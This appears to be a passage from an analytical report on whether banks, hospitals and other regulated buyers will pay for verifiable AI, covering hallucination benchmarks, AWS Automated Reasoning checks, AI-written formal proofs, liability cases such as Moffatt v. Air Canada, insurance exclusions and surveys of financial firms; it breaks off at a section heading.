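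The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes one of the clearest comparisons. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the launch that scoring only correct answers encourages a model to attempt everything, since a wrong guess costs no more than silence. The test therefore also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

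incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model guesses wrongly among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Every model was at its highest tested effort setting.

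A rate of 50% means that the model answered wrongly on half of the questions it didn't get right, not on half of all questions. Opus 5.5's net score on the test, which is right answers minus wrong ones, implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly. It answered half of the other 35% wrongly. The table converts the rates into outcomes per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
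|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 49.9 |

Which model is best depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and a missing or partial one is worth nothing. Opus 5.5 is best if a wrong answer costs less than about 55 cents, Carbon is best from there to about $4, and Argon is best above that. A wrong answer would cost most regulated buyers well over $4, so they can gain a lot of reliability just by choosing a more cautious language model.

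They don't necessarily pay more for it either. On the firm's wider set of tests, Carbon cost $7.76 per task at standard prices and Opus 5.5 cost $10.04. Access was a bigger obstacle, because Google was offering Carbon only to selected users in late October.

This competition hurts anyone selling assurable AI. In the invented example, where each error costs $5,000 and reviewers catch 90% of errors, halving the model's error rate to 1% would lower the price at which the assurable system can match the model from $5.20 to $0.20.

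Progress has been fast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original version of the test in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Ten months later, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on the same version (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). OpenAI cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy did not fall.

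But developers compete on other things too, and some of their newest models guess more. On the revised test, OpenAI's hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the newer model scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon, while accuracy rose ten points. The Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a developer who wants to top the ranking has more to gain by improving accuracy than by reducing hallucinations. A hospital would probably give avoiding hallucinations the greater weight.

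Buyers also have to be careful about whose figures they use. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured, which leaves out every question the model got right.

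### Rare failures and unanswered questions

A low average error rate doesn't put a limit on rare failures. By Lonkar's arithmetic, even if a model gave no wrong answer to the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience at its launch, that would show only that its error rate on similar questions is below about 0.05%. A hospital that sends a million replies a year could still send up to about 500 wrong ones. The test also counts a false date and a false drug dose equally, although only the false dose is likely to kill somebody.

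The questions are also deliberately hard, and the model must answer them from memory, whereas a bank would normally give it the relevant documents. The ranking is therefore a better guide to which models decline to answer rather than guess than to how often a model would make mistakes in a particular job.

Argon's caution also meant that it gave a partial answer or none to about half the questions, and someone else would have to deal with those. This lowers its V in the formula, just as V is lower for the assurable system because it could handle only 60% of the bank's requests. A buyer who needs a very low error rate may therefore have to keep many of its staff with either product. The cautious language model is still likely to be cheaper and to handle a wider range of requests, but its buyer has only test results to show that its answers are safe to use.

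## The case that buyers will pay for checks and proofs around language models

A buyer who wants more than test results can keep the language model and add checks or proofs around it. A bank, for example, can buy software that checks the model's answers against written rules, or have the model write ordinary software together with a proof that the software meets its specification. The model stays as opaque as before, but part of what it produces can be verified. If most regulated buyers choose this approach to reliability, they will spend a lot on formal verification without giving developers a reason to replace language models.

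Checks also suit buyers with cautious budgets because they can be added gradually. A bank can start with rules against its ten most expensive mistakes and add others later, whereas an assurable controller needs a specification of everything it has to do.

### How Amazon's checks work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which test a language model's answers against the customer's rules. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), AWS recommends them to firms in finance, healthcare and legal services.

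Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers staff questions about leave. The staff handbook gives paid family leave to anyone who has worked full-time for at least 12 months. According to the product's documentation, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the hospital starts by uploading the handbook. Language models then turn it into variables, such as months of full-time work, and logical rules that connect them. In this case the rule would be:

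qualifies for leave if and only if months of full-time work ≥ 12

AWS scores how well the rules match the handbook and links each rule to the sentence it came from. Someone at the hospital reviews the rules, tries them on sample questions and answers, and corrects any that give the wrong result. The hospital then saves a version of the rules that can't be changed and connects it to the chatbot.

A nurse writes that she has worked full-time for five months, and the chatbot tells her she qualifies. Language models translate the exchange into values for the variables: months of full-time work is 5, and "qualifies" is true. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, finds that these values contradict the rule. The software marks the answer as invalid and cites the rule. If the translation is ambiguous or the logic too complicated, it reports that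 instead.

The software doesn't block invalid answers itself, so the hospital has to program its chatbot to withhold them, rewrite them or ask the nurse for more information. The software needs the complete answer before it can start checking, and it works only in US English. AWS charges for every check, whatever the result.

Some firms are paying for these checks. *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, describes customers in six industries. But these are the seller's own examples, and they don't show how large the market is.

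Rules like these can also guide a model before it answers. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a financial agent that gets the rules in its prompt, rather than having them applied to its finished answers. This may prevent some errors, but the model can still fail to follow a rule.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026. Its original announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claims this accuracy "at detecting correct responses" but doesn't describe the test, give the number of wrong answers in it or report how many of those the check missed. "Up to" suggests a best result rather than a typical one.

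AWS's figure most naturally means that the check recognised 99% of correct answers as correct, but a check that approved every answer would score 100% on that measure. AWS may instead mean that 99% of the answers the check approves are correct. For the invented bank, whose model already gets 98% of requests right, that would only halve the error rate. Neither reading means that the check catches 99% of hallucinations, so a buyer can't use the figure to estimate k, the share of errors caught. The hospital would have to measure this itself by putting wrong answers about its own handbook through the check.

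AWS made an even bolder claim in its launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promising "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate and saying that the tools don't guess. This is true of the solver, but language models do the translation, and AWS acknowledges in its documentation that the accuracy of the result depends on that translation.

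### Correct logic, wrong facts

Suppose the nurse instead writes, "I joined 14 months ago and went full-time in the summer." She has been full-time for only five months, but the chatbot again says that she qualifies. If the translation records 14 months of full-time work, the solver compares 14 with 12 and approves the answer. The logic is correct, but it applies to someone who has worked full-time for 14 months. The nurse might arrange her leave and then find that the hospital won't pay for it.

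AWS uses several models for the translation and lets customers set a confidence threshold. These precautions should catch some mistakes, but the models can misread a vague sentence in the same way.

The check also misses anything the variables don't cover. In AWS's example, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The software might mark this as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

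Errors in the rules are more serious, because they can affect every answer on that subject, and the person who approves the rules may not notice. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the rules that determine who can use what in a cloud system. People reviewing changes to these rules got the hardest part of the task right only 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a tool that described exactly which requests the rules would allow. Leave rules are easier to read than cloud permissions, so hospital staff may do better than 39%, but the result suggests that the way a product presents its rules greatly affects how well people can check them. A plain-English summary by a language model isn't a safe alternative, because Vatsa and colleagues found that models explain these rules fluently but don't reason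 about them precisely enough.

Researchers are trying to make the translation safer. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a program that produces a second translation by a fixed procedure and uses a solver to check whether the two are equivalent. It gives no verdict when it can't determine this, so some sentences remain unchecked. Acar and Goldweber of AWS look for formulas that err in a known direction (*Safe Autoformalization*, 2026). For example, a rule that requires 15 months of full-time work is stricter than the handbook. A chatbot that promised leave only under that rule would never promise it to someone with too little service, although it would turn away some people who qualify. However, for statements in ordinary language, a language model has to judge whether one follows from another, so the guarantee still depends on that judgment being right.

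The cost of translating natural language into formal language, at least, is falling. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) reports that a small model trained on a larger model's translations did better than directly prompted frontier models and cost 5 to 20 times less to run.

### A checking layer for damage reports

Other checks compare a document with the information it came from. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system built with a German expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The expert's confidentiality duties prohibit sending case data to an outside company, so HAIMEDA runs on a single desktop computer, using a small language model that the researchers trained further on 899 old reports.

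Before the model writes a section, HAIMEDA checks that the expert has entered enough information. For a description of the damage, it might accept either the device's type, serial number and category, or the category, a description of what happened and the name of the party involved. The model can't start until one of these sets is complete.

Once the model has written a draft, HAIMEDA extracts the dates, numbers and identifiers and compares them with the expert's input, recognising the same date in different formats. Free text is harder to check because a true statement can use completely different words from the source, so HAIMEDA combines five measures of similarity. It looks for unsupported claims and for facts the draft left out. The expert then deals with the discrepancies and signs the report.

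Sigloch and Benzmüller tested the system by inserting false values and plausible false statements into some texts and removing important information from others. They ran 100 tests of each component.

| What HAIMEDA checks | Unsupported content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
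| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | 72% | 65% |

The 100% is for a simple check of whether required information is present, not whether it is true. The 83% is more surprising, since a serial number either matches the source or doesn't. The software probably misses some errors because it has to recognise a serial number in the text before it can compare it. The paper also has no figure for how often HAIMEDA flagged correct statements, which matters because an expert who gets many false alarms may start ignoring them.

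The expert finished reports 30% faster with HAIMEDA, not counting inspections and phone calls. Writing time halved and research time fell by a third, but the final review took twice as long. These figures come from six reports, three written with HAIMEDA and three without, by one expert who had helped design it, so they are only weak evidence of how much time other experts might save. Sigloch and Benzmüller also didn't test whether the expert would come to rely on HAIMEDA and overlook what it missed.

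### What the missed errors cost

HAIMEDA misses too many errors for some buyers, but for others its misses matter little. The invented bank lost $53.50 per request when its reviewers caught only 30% of errors and each error cost $5,000. Adding a $1 check that catches 72% of errors would cut the loss to $4.10, if the reviewers still caught 30% of the rest. With a check that catches 83%, the bank would earn $3.60, almost as much as the $3.70 it would earn with the assurable system. So a check that misses many errors can still be well worth its price, at least if those errors aren't also the ones that people find hardest to spot.

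A buyer who can't tolerate any errors is in a different position, because HAIMEDA has a 28% chance of giving no warning about a fabricated statement in a draft. To bring the bank's 2% error rate down to the assurable system's 0.01%, a check would have to catch 99.5% of errors. Five separate checks that each caught 72% could do this if their misses were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because a very plausible falsehood is likely to get past several checks.

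Even then, some errors would remain, so the buyer would do better to have ordinary software supply the facts that must be right. For example, the software could copy the serial number from the database into the report, and the language model could write the text around it. The expert would still have to verify every other statement that mattered.

### Proofs that AI writes

Code is much easier to prove things about than prose, but the amount of work has traditionally been an obstacle. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of code per person per working day.

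The work by Anthropic and Theorem on 123 open-source libraries took a few weeks, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic lists 15 authors, so even if all of them worked full-time for six weeks, the project took less than two person-years. This estimate leaves out the cost of running Claude and any earlier work on the tools, but the project still took far less effort than seL4.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude turned each test into a claim about every input up to a set size and then wrote a proof. A small trusted part of the proof checker Rocq verified each proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions at about 600,000 lines. That is too long for anyone to read, but if the checker is sound,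 the proof can be trusted unread. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, could make a program write past the end of its memory.

The comparison with seL4 overstates Claude's results, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program won't crash or misuse memory. Those proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time and that the hardware works properly. But OpenNET reports that Claude has also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

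Another limitation is that the 123 libraries' proofs apply to RISC-V, a type of chip that few banks or hospitals use for their main systems. Proofs are starting to cover x86, a much more common chip family. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a computer-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, which the team produced by combining frontier models with expert guidance. The proof covers only one program so far, but the team aims to develop a method that others can reuse.

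A bank could ask a language model for payment software with a proof that it meets its specification, and throw away anything that fails the proof check. Kleppmann would rather have such a proof than human review of the code, and would even prefer proven AI code to code written by hand. The finished program can run without the language model. The bank would own assurable software but not an assurable AI, because the program would do only the fixed job in its specification.

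Cyberattacks are making formally verified software more appealing. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes an attempted intrusion into the water system of the Monterrey area, home to more than five million people, in which the attackers used Claude and GPT models. Galois, which sells formal verification, argues that operators of critical systems can't keep up by fixing bugs one at a time. Proving that software is free of memory errors would remove a common way in, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who has stolen an employee's password.

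### Where the specification comes from

These projects were cheap partly because somebody had already written down what the software should do. The fuzz tests supplied the specification for the 123 libraries, and a published standard supplied the one for zlib. In an earlier project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, a program generated the specification from the original text. Models translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into another formal language and proved the translations correct. They managed 97% without help, and Theorem estimates the task would have taken people three months.

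Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes the specification and the model of the environment. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but other evidence supports them. OpenNET describes an interpreter for part of the Python language that Claude wrote, along with a proof that it behaves like the standard version. When the researchers ran over 1.7 million random programs on both, the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases, but a buyer who heard only that the interpreter was "proven" might not have expected any differences.

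The label "formally verified" is hard for buyers to rely on. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has brought the technique into the mainstream within a year, but doesn't feel confident when told a system has been verified, because people use the phrase for very different things. A hospital would need to read the specification to know what had been verified, and few hospitals employ anyone who can.

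### Work that nobody has specified

Much regulated work has no specification. When a doctor writes a letter to send home with a patient, no document defines what a good letter contains. Software can check that the doses match the patient's record, but it can't prove that the letter mentions everything the family doctor needs to know. HAIMEDA's lowest score, 65%, was for this kind of omission.

Even written rules often leave room for judgement. The hospital's handbook might require "reasonable notice" before leave. The hospital could define this as 14 days so software can check it, but the software would then enforce a rule that isn't in the handbook and that an employment tribunal might disagree with. HKU SPACE's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), another repost of an AWS article, acknowledges that automated reasoning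 can't handle ambiguous situations and is unsuitable for subjective decisions.

This limits what a rule-based check is worth. If 40% of the invented bank's errors break a written rule and the check catches 95% of those, it catches 38% of all errors. At $10,000 per error, with reviewers who catch 90% of the rest, the bank earns $3.10 per request. Without the check it would lose $3.50, so the check is well worth $1. But the bank would earn more with the assurable system ($3.40) or with the better check in the earlier example ($9.50).

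Assurable designs also need specifications, so this weakness gives them little advantage. Where nobody can say precisely what counts as an error, buyers will probably choose an ordinary language model with human review and perhaps a check on details such as doses.

AI could help write the missing specifications, as ARIA now hopes its tools will. But even if proofs cost less, people would still have to decide whether a specification describes what they want, and doctors in the same hospital may disagree about what belongs in a letter.

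The range of work that software can check may still grow as firms use more agents. An agent that pays invoices has to specify an amount, a recipient and an account. A bank can therefore enforce a rule such as "no payment above $10,000 without a second approval" without knowing how the agent reached its decision. That rule would not stop a $9,000 payment to the wrong supplier.

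## Who pays when an AI system is wrong

People who expect a market for verifiable AI assume that the organisation that bought a system will usually bear the loss from the system's mistakes, such as when an agent pays $9,000 to the wrong supplier and nobody can get the money back. The law largely supports this assumption, but the buyer's actual share also depends on how many victims claim and how much of the loss it can pass on to its vendor, customers or an insurer.

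### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but didn't get the refund.

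In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02.

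Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not supply the contract terms it relied on. A company with good test records would have had a better defence. A proof might also help, but a company has little reason to pay extra for one where the law requires only reasonable care.

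The chatbot's design made no difference to the result. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Air Canada may well have used a simple scripted program. If that program contained the wrong refund rule, a proof that it always followed its rules would not have helped Moffatt or the airline.

The award is also small. If each chatbot conversation saves an airline C$5 of staff time, the award equals the savings from about 162 conversations, not counting staff time spent on the dispute. The invented bank from earlier sections would have to lose about $6,440 per error before the assurable system became the better purchase.

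The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a court or regulator may treat a chatbot's false answer as a statement by the business that deployed it. The same principle may apply to errors in finance or medicine, which could cost far more than a lost discount.

### How contracts divide the loss

Companies that deploy language models often buy them from software vendors, which pay the models' developers for access. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report by Hill and Pocock from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, says that courts and regulators increasingly hold the deploying company accountable rather than the vendor.

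The deploying company can try to recover its loss from the vendor, but standard contracts let it recover little. These contracts offer no warranty of the system's performance and cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Vendors usually give an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses from certain claims. But according to the law firm Honigman, this indemnity is for intellectual property claims, and the cap generally applies to it too. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $100,000 a year could recover at most $100,000, however large its loss.

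Suppose a bank pays a vendor $100,000 a year for an assistant, and the vendor pays the developer $30,000 a year for the underlying model on similar terms. The assistant gives 100 customers the same wrong answer, which costs each of them $10,000. The table shows the best possible result for the bank, in which the vendor and the developer both pay up to their caps.

| Who bears the $1 million loss | Every customer claims | A quarter of customers claim |
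|---|---|---|
| Customers | $0 | $750,000 |
| Bank | $900,000 | $150,000 |
| Vendor | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Developer | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Without a performance warranty, the bank may recover nothing for a wrong answer. Even if the bank has a valid claim, the vendor may not have the money to pay it. Honigman notes that the insurance policies most relevant to AI vendors often exclude losses from hallucinations.

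In the invented example, the bank loses $9,000 per error if every customer claims, which is enough to make the assurable system the better purchase. If only a quarter claim, it loses $1,500 and should buy the language model. So the number of customers who claim matters more to the choice of design than the cap on the vendor's liability.

Many people would give up on a small claim. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for about three months, and the decision came 15 months after the first refund request. A regulated buyer can rely less on customers giving up, because a supervisor may order a bank, for example, to compensate everyone affected.

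Companies can also refuse in advance to cover some losses. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase announced that it was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, 2026). The bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026). This policy is about other companies' AI, so we can't infer from it whether JPMorgan could avoid paying for its own AI's errors.

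Professionals who use AI at work take on personal risk and extra checking that their employer's accounts may not show. In 2024, Hu, Yao and Lu interviewed 24 people in fields such as law and healthcare for *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025). The users felt exposed because it was unclear how responsibility was divided among developers, providers and employers. One consultant feared losing "the credibility of my entire career" if confidential information leaked. Some treated every output as an unverified draft, and one analyst complained that this just added auditing work.

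Their fear of personal consequences is reasonable. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reports that cases in which courts caught lawyers or self-represented litigants misusing generative AI increased sevenfold during 2025. This gives professionals a reason to want answers they can trace, as HASH found among drug-company staff. But their employers choose the software and may not take the risk to employees' careers into account.

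### How fast lawsuits are growing

If more victims sue, buyers will bear more of the cost of errors. US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a widely repeated figure from Hill and Pocock's report. Gallagher Re produced the report with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) uses the figure to warn banks about their exposure.

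The trade press's accounts of the report omit the starting count and differ on the dates. Risk & Insurance gives 2021 to 2025, while Captive.com's *Gallagher Re: AI Risks Expose Gaps in Insurance Coverage* (2026) gives an increase of 978.1% from 2020 to 2025. If the percentage compares filings in the first and last years, a rise from 32 to 345 would fit it exactly. Those counts are inferred, but they are consistent with other figures from the report. Filings grew 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025, so 345 lawsuits in 2025 would mean about 146 in 2024 and 92 in 2023. The reported total of more than 700 since 2020 is then plausible.

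The percentage is probably so large because there were few lawsuits at the start, when hardly any companies used generative AI.

Other counts also show rapid growth but include far fewer lawsuits. The consulting firm J.S. Held (2026) recorded 426 AI lawsuits by the end of June 2026. It counted 73 in the first half of that year, or 86% of the total for 2025, which implies about 85 lawsuits in 2025. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) lists 94 federal cases in 2025, up from 7 in 2022. This 1,243% increase is larger than the well-known figure, but the final-year count is only about a quarter as large.

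More importantly, many of these lawsuits are not about wrong answers. Patent and copyright claims make up 23% of the cases in Gallagher Re's count, and copyright and content-creator cases dominate J.S. Held's. OpenAI, a developer, is a defendant in 71 of the 168 cases on AI Law Wiki's list. A publisher's lawsuit against a developer for copying its books gives a hospital no reason to buy verifiable AI. The 978% figure is therefore poor evidence that buyers pay for their systems' errors, although a smaller group of the lawsuits behind it may be about that.

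### What European law will change

Consumers in the EU have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. A revised Product Liability Directive will extend this right to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, will count as a manufacturer. ActuIA explains that if a defect in the agent causes physical or psychological injury, or destroys data that the victim didn't use for work, the manufacturer will have to pay even if it wasn't at fault. It won't be able to use a contract to avoid paying the victim.

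The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt, and it won't help a bank customer who gets bad advice. It matters much more for products that can injure patients. A patient could claim directly from the vendor of a faulty dosing system, which might reduce the hospital's share of the damages. The vendor has a stronger reason to prevent rare errors, because it can no longer escape liability by showing that it tested the product carefully.

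The directive puts opaque products at a disadvantage, although it doesn't reward proofs as such. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the victim to prove and the victim can show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, which should be easier if engineers can reconstruct exactly why the system recommended a dose. A vendor of medical AI might therefore save on legal costs by choosing a design that can be verified. Nobody knows yet how much it would save, because courts have not yet applied the rule to a language model.

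A separate AI Liability Directive, meant to help victims prove that a company was at fault, might have made financial losses easier to claim. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act.

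The AI Act mainly sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong. Its strictest duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses it lists and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the delay only gave the EU more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems largely in place.

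Those demands depend little on whether a system can be verified. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, points out that the Act's definition of AI is technology-neutral. It covers both language models and symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and which Ludvigsen calls fully predictable. The one exception is simple software, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The high-risk duties would therefore apply to a neurosymbolic system that learned from data but not to a bank's fixed payment limit.

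The EU's harmonised standards could still give verifiable designs an advantage. Under the Act, a high-risk system that meets these standards is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements. If a future standard allowed a formal proof in place of months of testing, vendors of verifiable systems could get to market more cheaply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

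### What insurers will cover

A company can insure against large losses, but most ordinary policies cover AI errors poorly. Risk & Insurance explains that cyber insurance covers events such as data breaches but usually not losses from hallucinations. Technology errors-and-omissions policies protect the companies that supply AI, not those that deploy it. Product liability insurance may pay if an AI-controlled machine hurts someone, but not if an algorithm causes only financial loss.

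General liability insurance is getting narrower too. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to adopt standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI. In Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a co-founder of Testudo predicts that 95% of insurers will adopt the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells cover for the resulting gap, so it has a commercial interest in the prediction.

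Insurance exclusions strengthen the case for verifiable AI because they leave the buyer with more of the loss. New policies that cover AI errors weaken that case by shifting some of the loss to insurers. Munich Re's aiSure guarantees the performance of AI systems. Armilla, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, requires continuing assessments of a model's quality. Testudo covers companies that deploy generative AI against lawsuits and doesn't require invasive audits, according to Independent Agent.

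The effect of insurance on buyers depends on how insurers set their prices. At $10,000 per error, the invented bank's expected loss is $20 per request with the language model and $0.60 with the assurable system. If the insurer charged those amounts, the assurable system would still be the better choice. If the insurer couldn't tell the designs apart and charged every client $10 per request, the bank would earn $6.50 per request with the language model. With the assurable system, it would do best to skip insurance and earn $3.40. The bank would therefore do better with the language model, because other clients' premiums would cover part of its losses. The insurer could keep charging this price only while enough low-risk clients stayed.

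A lower premium for a provable system would be direct evidence that the market rewards verifiability. But when insurers discuss pricing, they mostly talk about testing. In The Royal Gazette, a Gallagher Re executive asks whether insurers should estimate risk from past lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, in Insurance Business, describes a call for tests that use realistic inputs and deliberate attacks and are repeated as developers update their models. Without independent access to the models, insurers might charge everyone extra for uncertainty. An assurable system could benefit from such access because it would give an insurer more to examine, but a well-tested language model could benefit too.

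Researchers disagree about whether insurance will make AI safer. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will set prices in a way that encourages companies to reduce AI risks. In reply, the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers could find good safety practices and spread them among their clients. Testudo's decision not to use invasive audits fits Schwarcz and Wolff's view better, because an insurer that doesn't look closely at a system can hardly reward its design.

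Insurers may care most about verifiability when many clients rely on the same model. Risk & Insurance reports a concern that one serious flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated companies at once. Insurers can learn little about such an event from past claims, and tests could miss the flaw for the same reason the developer did. A proven limit on the worst case would be more useful to an insurer than a low average error rate. But if a hundred hospitals bought controllers with the same mistaken world model, the insurer could face a hundred claims even though every controller had a valid proof.

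## What banks and other financial firms buy

Recent surveys suggest that financial firms mostly buy language models rather than verifiable AI, but keep them away from the riskiest decisions. Credit scoring is different, because many lenders still use models that a person can read. If regulated buyers want verifiable AI, banks should be among the first customers, because they have more experience than most buyers in checking mathematical models. Many employ specialists who do little else, and one wrong payment can cost a bank far more than a chatbot saves.

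### What firms around the world use

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations operating in 151 jurisdictions. The figures for buyers come from 352 of them, made up of 203 fintechs (financial companies built around new technology) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. The other respondents were 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators.

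Of the 352 firms, 71% were adopting generative AI, which produces text, code or images and includes language models. Agents were less common: 52% of firms were using them, and more than half of those were only running pilots. Classical machine learning was still slightly more common than generative AI, at 75%. That category includes both readable scorecards and opaque models, so the figure doesn't show how many firms had bought models they could fully analyse.

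The most common uses, including pilots, were process automation (79%), data visualisation (75%), software engineering (75%), customer support (74%) and managing data and knowledge (69%). Fewer firms used AI to detect fraud (57%) or model credit risk (54%). Most of the popular uses are internal, so staff have a chance to correct mistakes before they reach customers.

Firms are buying language models even though they know about hallucination. In the survey, 70% of firms named hallucinations and unreliable output among the most important risks. If every firm answered the questions on both adoption and risks, at least 41% are adopting generative AI while also rating its errors as a top risk.

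Only 37% of financial firms were concerned about being unable to explain a model, compared with 56% of regulators. This is some of the clearest evidence that firms want reliability more than verifiability. Regulators care more about verifiability, and 79% of them called explainability critical or important to their objectives. Only half of firms had adopted methods for explaining their AI.

Money may be part of the reason. Just over half of the firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, which would barely pay for one experienced engineer to write and maintain a specification but buys a lot of language model use. Many firms would also struggle to compare the two products as the invented bank does, because 55% of firms, and 76% of large institutions, find it difficult to measure the value of their AI.

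Firms and regulators also disagree about who should answer for an AI's mistakes. The most common answer among regulators, given by 38%, is that the regulated firm should bear the main responsibility, but only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agree. Firms and vendors more often want to decide case by case. A firm that expects its vendor to share the loss will pay less for assurance, even if a court later makes the firm cover the whole loss.

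The sample isn't a good guide to large banks because participation was voluntary, firms reported their own progress, and 37% of them have about 50 employees or fewer. But the pattern is similar among the traditional institutions alone, where 75% are adopting generative AI and 45% are adopting agents.

### What British firms let agents do

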